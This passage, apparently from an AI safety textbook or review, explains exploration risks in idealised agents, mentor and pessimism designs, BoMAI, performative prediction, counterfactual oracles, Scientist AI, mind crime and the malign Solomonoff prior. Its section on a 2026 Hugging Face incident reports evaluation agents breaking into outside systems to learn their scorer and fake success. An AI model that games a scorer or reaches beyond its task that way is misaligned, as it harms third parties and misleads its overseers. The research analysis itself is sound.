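| 5,000 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

The proof works for any event that would appear in the agent's history, so "the building burns down" could replace "the robot is destroyed". A similar result holds for agents whose shortfall approaches zero only on average.

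However, the theorem sets no time limit. Suppose the robot opens the door on day t with probability 1/t. It will never stop opening the door, but it will do so only about 14 times in the first million days, and its chance of surviving that long is about 99%. The expected number of openings would reach 1,000 only after about 10⁴³⁴ days. This makes the theorem less alarming for any single danger. But the agent also has to try every other computable plan in every situation that keeps recurring, so it faces many dangers at once.

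### Deciding not to find out

The second world in the proof is very strange, and a sensible agent would think it extremely unlikely. The agent has to explore so much because the guarantee covers every computable environment, however improbable, so an agent that gives up the guarantee can stop exploring.

Cohen and colleagues show this with a Bayesian agent that has two options. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that it will always give 0. The agent values a reward 10% less for each step of delay. At the start, it thinks the second option has a 25% chance of giving 1 immediately, so one try is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59, which is more than 0.5. If the agent tries the second option at step 100 and gets 0, it thinks the chance that the option will ever give 1 is 1 in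 103. Another try is then worth at most 1/103 + (102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.46, so the agent never tries again. If the second option would have started giving 1 at step 101, the agent gets only half the reward it could have had from then on.

AIXI may stop exploring for the same reason, and Cohen and colleagues think stopping is reasonable given their theorem. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something enormously valuable.

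### Agents that value knowledge for itself

Other agents' only goal is to explore. Laurent Orseau introduced these *knowledge-seeking agents* in 2011, and their utility is what they learn about their environment. According to *AIXIjs*, one reason to study them is that they do not depend on an arbitrary reward. Once the designers have chosen an agent's hypotheses and prior, how much the agent knows is an objective quantity.

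*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes two versions. An *entropy-seeking* agent wants observations that are hard to predict. An *information-seeking* agent, which Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2013, wants observations that change its beliefs about which environment it is in. It maximizes

information gain = entropy of its beliefs before − entropy of its beliefs after.

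The difference matters when the world contains noise. A screen of random static keeps surprising the first agent, while the second learns nothing more from it after working out that the static is random. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that the entropy-seeking agent works badly in environments that involve chance, because noise distracts it from telling environments apart.

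An information-seeking agent is a better scientist, but the damage its experiments cause does not lower its utility. Suppose the robot can run one of three experiments, each of which would answer a yes-or-no question.

| Experiment | Robot's belief | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Open an unlocked cupboard | 50% chance it is empty | 1 bit |
| Cut the power to a server room | 50% chance the backup starts | 1 bit |
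| Knock over a familiar kind of vase | 99% chance it breaks | 0.08 bits |

The robot has no reason to prefer the cupboard to the server room. It doesn't seek damage for its own sake, and it has little reason to break a vase when it already knows the result. It would also avoid actions that it expected to end its learning, but it would protect people only if they were useful to its research. A much more capable agent could see cutting a city's power as an informative experiment. It would also seek energy and instruments, for the same reason that the paperclip maker seeks more computers. These claims are deduced from the definition of a knowledge-seeking agent, since nobody has built one capable of such things.

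One advantage of the goal is that a knowledge-seeking agent, unlike one rewarded for what it sees, would gain nothing from putting a photograph in front of its camera, because it would already know what it would see.

### Letting a mentor explore

Some common precautions require the knowledge that the agent lacks. Cohen and colleagues' review of safe exploration covers practising in a simulator and taking only actions after which the agent can probably return to its current state. But the robot can learn about the stairwell in a simulator only if the designers knew to include a stairwell, and it can't judge whether it could return through a door without a model of what is behind that door.

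A mentor can supply some of this knowledge. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called *Mentee*, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching, the more likely it is to hand over control. Its prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its chance of handing over control approaches zero. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, provided its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and its effective horizon stays bounded. It can outperform the mentor by planning with what it has learned.

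Mentee was tested in a simulated grid of 100 cells. Some cells paid rewards, and others were traps that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 at every step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and three agents designed for asymptotic optimality, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The test favoured Mentee because the mentor knew about every danger.

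Mentee isn't guaranteed to find anything its mentor never tries, so if the mentor always avoids the unused door, Mentee may never find the shortcut. The safety guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee could still generalize badly and destroy itself while acting on its own model. A mentor who instead watches and steps in would disturb the agent less, but has to recognize danger in time. Cohen and colleagues suspect that in complex environments, a mentor may fail to recognize certain dangerous sequences of actions when the agent begins them, even if the mentor would never stumble into them.

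Plaut and colleagues examine how often an agent needs to ask a mentor for help. In their model, the agent tries to maximize the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. They prove that, in general, an algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless, their algorithm can learn it safely, and both its regret and its rate of asking approach zero as the horizon grows.

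*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains why this requires a stricter standard than usual. Most regret guarantees require only that the average loss per step approach zero. But small risks add up over many steps, so here the total added risk must approach zero.

### Pessimism about the unknown

An agent can also avoid dangerous experiments by assuming that unfamiliar acts will turn out badly. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ranks its world models by probability and keeps just enough of the most probable ones for their combined probability to exceed a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest. The safety check of Bengio and colleagues also uses the worst case over a set of plausible models, but only to reject plans, whereas this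 agent uses it to choose its whole policy.

Suppose the robot's usual route is worth 0.7. The robot estimates that the unused door has a 90% chance of leading to a shortcut worth 0.9, an 8% chance of leading to a detour worth 0.5, and a 2% chance of leading to the stairwell, worth 0.

| Threshold β | Possibilities kept | Worst-case value of the door | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | shortcut | 0.9 | door |
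| 0.95 | shortcut, detour | 0.5 | usual route |
| 0.99 | all three | 0 | usual route |

On average the door is worth 0.85, so an ordinary planner would open it.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent, meaning one with a high enough β, *respects precedent*. If an event has never happened before and belongs to a class that the designers fix in advance, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers do not have to describe the event itself, so this can cover accidents that nobody has thought of, which a list of forbidden outcomes cannot do.

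But the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, and an agent that never caused anything unprecedented could not discover a new medicine. Pessimism also discourages exploration, so this agent needs a mentor too. It asks for help when a guess drawn from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do sufficiently better than the agent's own worst-case value. If the mentor causes an accident, the theorem no longer protects against the agent repeating it. The agent also needs far too much computation to build, and its guarantees hold only if the true environment is among its hypotheses.

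### Confining the agent to an episode

An agent that counts only immediate rewards has no reason to run an experiment whose results would be useful only later. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses this in a design called BoMAI. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room, where it exchanges text with a human operator who gives it rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining rewards are zero. The agent maximizes only the current episode's reward, which is settled before it can affect anything outside the room, so power over the outside world is useless to it.

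A separate rule makes the agent learn by having a human mentor choose all the actions in some episodes. Such episodes are more likely when the agent expects to learn more, and, as with Mentee, they become rarer over time.

The incentive also depends on the agent's world model. The agent might model the reward as the number the operator enters or as the number in the computer's memory, which someone outside could alter later. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit the evidence, but the second would give the agent a reason to influence the outside world. The design therefore gives less prior weight to models that need more memory to predict events within an episode. If each extra memory cell halves the weight, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

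Cohen and colleagues assume that any dangerous model that is accurate enough needs more memory than the true model. If so, they prove, a large enough penalty on memory use means the agent will probably end up using only harmless models. Their evidence for the assumption is indirect: among successful agents on a public leaderboard, those in larger environments used more memory.

BoMAI cannot act directly in the world, and it has no incentive to consider long-term results, even though its operator may act on an answer that is convincing but wrong. The proof covers only the agent's eventual behaviour, so only an informal argument supports its safety while its model is still poor, which is when it has the most incentive to experiment. Like the pessimistic agent, BoMAI requires far too much computation to build.

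### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt judged that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal answers. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the scorer accept a false success.

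Other accounts differ in emphasis. In a short post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents' written reasoning most often gave learning about the scorer as the reason, but that some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks or shared infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes attempts to look up solutions as a main cause.

The scorer was part of the agents' environment, so on METR's reading this was a harmful attempt to improve a world model. It also shows how an error in a model can lead agents to seek information. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version had no such check, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

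The incident supports the general claim that agents may do harm to learn something useful, but it does not test the exploration theorem. The theorem applies to agents that must keep trying everything, and nobody has shown that these agents were like that. They sought the information in order to pass, so they were not knowledge-seeking agents either. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task and went ahead, so they were not simply ignorant of the danger.

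The agents' motives are also uncertain. An agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced them. The agents may therefore have investigated the scorer partly out of habit, without calculating what the information was worth.

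## Can predicting do harm by itself?

Designers could try to prevent resource seizures and dangerous experiments by building a system that only predicts. It would answer questions using data that people gave it and have no other way to act. But people act on its answers, so its forecasts can change the events they describe. A very detailed model of a person might also be able to suffer. An ideal predictor could also come to rely on hypotheses that contain scheming agents.

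The evidence is strongest for forecasts that change events. Such forecasts are common in everyday life, and researchers have reproduced the effect in small experiments. The worry about suffering depends on an unsettled question about consciousness. The argument about scheming agents has the least support, because it needs the most assumptions and concerns a predictor that nobody can build.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

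*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake.

A performative prediction can do harm even if nothing in the predictor's training rewards influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) repeats a medical example in which a model rated asthma patients as at lower risk from pneumonia. Their risk was lower because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If doctors had relied on the model and treated them less, the patients would have been in danger.

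A bank run shows how a reward for accuracy can make matters worse. Suppose a troubled bank has a 50% chance of failing. If a public forecast puts the chance at 90% or more, depositors will rush to withdraw their money, and the chance will rise to 95%. If a predictor announces a probability q and the actual chance of failure is p, its expected log loss (lower is better) is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

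| Announced chance | Depositors | Actual chance | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | stay | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | stay | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | withdraw | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Announcements of 0.5 and 0.95 would each prove correct, but 0.95 has a much lower expected loss. A predictor that minimises its expected loss will therefore announce 0.95 and cause the run. Log loss normally rewards honesty because, when the probability p is fixed, announcing p gives the lowest expected loss. Here the announcement also changes p, so the predictor can lower its expected loss by making the outcome more certain.

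The predictor chooses the forecast with the lowest expected loss, whether or not that forecast leads to disaster. If announcing 0.02 would calm depositors enough to reduce the chance of failure to 2%, the expected loss would be only 0.10, so the same predictor would announce 0.02 and the bank would probably survive.

### Landing on a forecast or choosing one

A predictor can reach 0.95 without choosing it for its effects. Perdomo and colleagues define the *performative risk* of a model with settings θ as

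PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

where D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ is the loss. A model is *performatively optimal* if it minimises this risk, taking its own influence into account. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that result from its use. In the bank example, 0.5 and 0.95 are both stable, but only 0.95 is optimal.

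Developers often retrain a model on data produced by using the previous version. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a cycle in which developers optimise the model and its use then shifts the data. If a model starts by predicting a 0.5 chance of failure, half of such banks will fail, and retraining will keep the prediction at 0.5. If it starts at 0.95, perhaps because its first data came from a panic, 95% of them will fail and the prediction will stay at 0.95. The model at 0.95 does as much damage as a predictor that selects the run, but this training does not push a model from 0.5 to 0.95.

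Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is suitably curved and the data change little enough when the model changes. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. The bank example breaks these conditions, because raising the forecast from 0.89 to 0.90 starts a run. Even without such a jump, stability doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding stable models converge on the model with the highest performative risk.

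When a forecast affects the outcome, the forecast with the lowest expected error may differ from the probability it produces. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose a forecast f makes the chance of heads 0.6 + 0.2f. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But a forecast of 83% has the lowest expected squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the expected squared error from 0.188 to 0.183.

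Checking forecasts against outcomes may not reveal this influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes while making forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from those outcomes. If a forecast gives a bank run a 95% chance and the run happens, the forecast looks excellent even if it helped cause the run. Judging whether it did harm requires estimating what would have happened under a different forecast.

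### Learners that shifted their own data

Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners would exploit their influence on later data. In one task, a learner had to predict two random numbers at each step. Both averaged zero, so guessing zero for each was best for the current step. But if the learner guessed above 0.5 for one number, the other would be exactly zero at the next step. On average, a guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error and, if the other number has a variance of 1, reduces the next step's error by 1.

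Ordinary training reduced only the current error, and the learners guessed zero as intended. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to make the high guess later had lower errors, so the procedure copied them. In large populations, learners often manipulated the data, although the researchers had not changed the measure of error.

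In a second task, agents chose between cooperating and defecting. Defecting raised the current reward by 0.5 but lowered the next one by 1. The researchers set the agents to maximise only the current reward, so they should always have defected. Population-based training again led many of them to cooperate. Q-learning, a standard method used here without a population, also led to cooperation in three of five runs. The agents in those runs usually repeated their last action, so they tended to be cooperating when the reward for earlier cooperation arrived.

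The researchers also simulated a news service in which showing people a topic increased their interest in it, and people who disliked the top article used the service less. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and drove some types of users away sooner. Because the researchers built these effects into the simulation, it shows that a training method can amplify them, but it doesn't show how strong they are in real people.

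Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's influence benefited another instead. This nearly eliminated the problem in most versions of the two simple tasks but did not work in the news simulation.

### An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose changing the reward instead. An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. In their *counterfactual oracle*, a random event E occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the answer. If people do read the answer, the oracle gets nothing. Its reward is

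R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. The oracle therefore does best by answering E(F | E), the expected value if nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms that the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts disappears, because the world in which people read the answer has no effect on the reward.

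In the bank example, the counterfactual oracle would announce 0.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would otherwise have earned 6 and the oracle predicted 6, the company earned 7.8. For that company, only a published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones, so the design gives up some accuracy to remove the incentive.

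A forecast made as if nobody will read it can still influence the people who do. If depositors would panic at any forecast above 40%, an oracle's answer of 50% would start a bank run. For warnings, however, this kind of forecast is often the most useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because someone acts on them. One example is an estimate of how many people a flood would kill without a warning.

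The oracle can answer only questions that the automatic system can score. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, for example, the answer is useful only if doctors would test the treatment even when the answer was hidden. People must also not ask a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is hidden, because the first oracle might then predict a world influenced by the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides answers only in the world model used for planning. No real answers are lost, but the result depends on that model.

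### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Scientist AI, a powerful predictor that has no goals of its own and could help researchers and check the plans of other AI systems. The paper concedes that a system trained to maximise the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for preventing this. The training data would record most text as claims, such as "this author wrote that X". The predictor would have to infer whether X is true, so it would learn to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Developers would train it on a fixed set of data and would never adjust it or choose between versions based on the effects of its answers. That rule excludes the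 kind of selection that corrupted Krueger and colleagues' learners.

A separate program would decide which predictions to release. It would look for a value q that remains the predictor's estimate after taking the announcement into account:

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q))

Here Q is the predictor's probability for y given the context x. In the bank example, 0.5 and 0.95 both satisfy the equation. The predictor would still forecast the run, but the program would choose which probability to report, using explicit rules that people had audited, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. The program could also withhold the answer.

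Bengio and colleagues' 2026 theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Before training starts, R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any one level of training error. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious plot would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards harm, but they measure neither number. A sceptic would dispute these two claims, since the theorem follows from them in a line of algebra. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the predictor.

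LawZero, the nonprofit behind the paper, announced the framework in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues instead that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as an agent. This could happen if someone repeatedly asked it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and carried out the answer. The predictor would then be the world model of an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends combining the predictor with partly independent checks.

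The rule against learning from consequences may be hardest to follow between training runs. The design allows developers to add the observed results of earlier forecasts to later datasets. If they also kept whichever model designs made the best forecasts after deployment, they would be doing population-based training by hand.

### Could a model of a person suffer?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes *mind crime*, a harm that could happen entirely inside a computer. An AI system might simulate people in great detail to learn about human psychology, expose them to different situations, record their reactions and then delete them. If the simulated people were conscious, the system could mistreat and kill vast numbers of them just to improve its predictions.

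The argument depends on the right kind of information processing being enough for consciousness, whether a brain or a computer does it. No experiment has settled whether this view, known as *functionalism*, is correct. Many philosophers accept it. Others think consciousness requires living tissue or the physical structure of a brain. If they are right, simulated pain would not hurt anyone.

The argument also assumes that an agent would have a reason to build such detailed models. The delivery robot needs only a person's position and speed to predict whether they will block a corridor, so simulating their brain would waste computation. An agent would have more reason to add detail if it had to answer questions about a particular person's thoughts and had plenty of computing power. But nobody knows how much detail consciousness requires, so a model far simpler than a brain might be conscious.

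Even a small chance that a simulation is conscious could matter when there are many simulations. If a certain kind of simulation has a 1% chance of being conscious, running a million of them creates 10,000 conscious subjects on average. That average is a little misleading because the simulations are alike, so probably either all or none of them are conscious. A penalty on an agent's impact would offer little protection if it measured only changes outside the computer.

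One precaution would be to test each model before the agent may run it. Yudkowsky has called such a test a *nonperson predicate*. As with a safety check on plans, only one kind of error is acceptable. The test may reject harmless models, but it must never approve a conscious one. A test that approved only simple models, such as one consisting of a position and a speed, would probably meet this requirement. It is harder to design a test that also approves models detailed enough to be useful.

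Researchers cannot check the test against known cases, because they have no program that everyone agrees is conscious. They cannot rely on the model's output either, because an accurate model of a person in pain will produce the words "it hurts" whether or not it feels anything. An agent that searches for the most accurate model that passes the test is also likely to find models that the test wrongly passes, for the same reason that a planner finds the errors in its world model.

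### Hypotheses that contain reasoners

Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that gives shorter programs more weight, considers programs that simulate entire universes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that beings inside these programs might manipulate its predictions. Mark Xu develops the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. It can be broken into five premises:

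1. Some short programs simulate universes with simple laws, such as the Game of Life.
2. Intelligent beings with goals develop in some of these universes and gain great computing power.
3. Some of these beings work out that reasoners in other universes use this kind of predictor for important decisions, and they want to influence those decisions.
4. They can write a sequence of their choice in a part of their universe that a short program would read as its output.
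5. Programs that read these sequences have at least as much weight as the program that describes the predictor's real surroundings.

The beings would copy the predictor's observations correctly until an important decision, then write whatever would lead the reasoner to act as they wanted. Earlier observations would not expose them, because their program would have matched every one.

Premise 5 is more plausible than it may seem, because the honest program has to specify which data to output as well as describe the real world. For example, it might have to pick out the readings of one particular camera in a vast universe. The beings can concentrate on data that matter to important decisions, and write in whatever place is easiest for a program to find.

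Suppose the laws of both universes take equally many bits to describe, and the honest program needs another 300 bits to locate the camera. The beings' program needs 200 to locate their output, but they divide their efforts among 2⁶⁰ possible sequences, which reduces the weight of each as much as 60 extra bits would. Their program then has a 40-bit advantage, which gives it about a trillion times the honest program's weight. If they had to divide their efforts among 2¹⁴⁰ sequences, the honest program would have the same advantage over theirs. Nobody knows the real numbers, so premise 5 is little more than a guess.

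Even if all five premises hold, the beings could not mislead the predictor forever, because the limit on its total excess log loss allows only a limited number of confident mistakes. The argument is that the beings would time those mistakes to do the most damage.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so beings inside a program cannot run it or simulate anyone who does. A commenter replied that these beings would only need to understand the predictor well enough to influence it, which could take much less computation. For example, people can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without calculating its moves.

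A realistic predictor also has limited computing power, and could not simulate a universe for long enough for intelligent life to develop. A hypothesis could influence such a predictor only if it reached similar predictions by a much faster method. Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory containing a hidden agenda would make worse predictions, because planning would use up computation. They add that hidden instructions would make a theory longer and so less probable from the start. The limit on computation is the stronger objection, because the point about length does not answer Christiano, whose beings develop from simple laws and need no extra instructions.

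Another objection is that the predictor might be right to take these hypotheses seriously. If the best available reasoning implies that we may be in a simulation whose controllers will interfere, then a predictor that expects interference is not under attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* reports that its author used to hold this view but has since become somewhat less sceptical of Christiano's argument. A commenter there suggests that the problem may concern decisions more than predictions, because a reasoner could refuse to do what the simulators want. If the simulators expected it to refuse, they would have less reason to try to influence it.

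No experiment supports premises 2 to 5, and today's neural networks do not predict by weighing every possible program. The argument is therefore mainly a challenge to Solomonoff induction as an ideal of good reasoning. It would become a practical concern only if someone built a predictor that searched through explanations powerful enough to contain reasoners.
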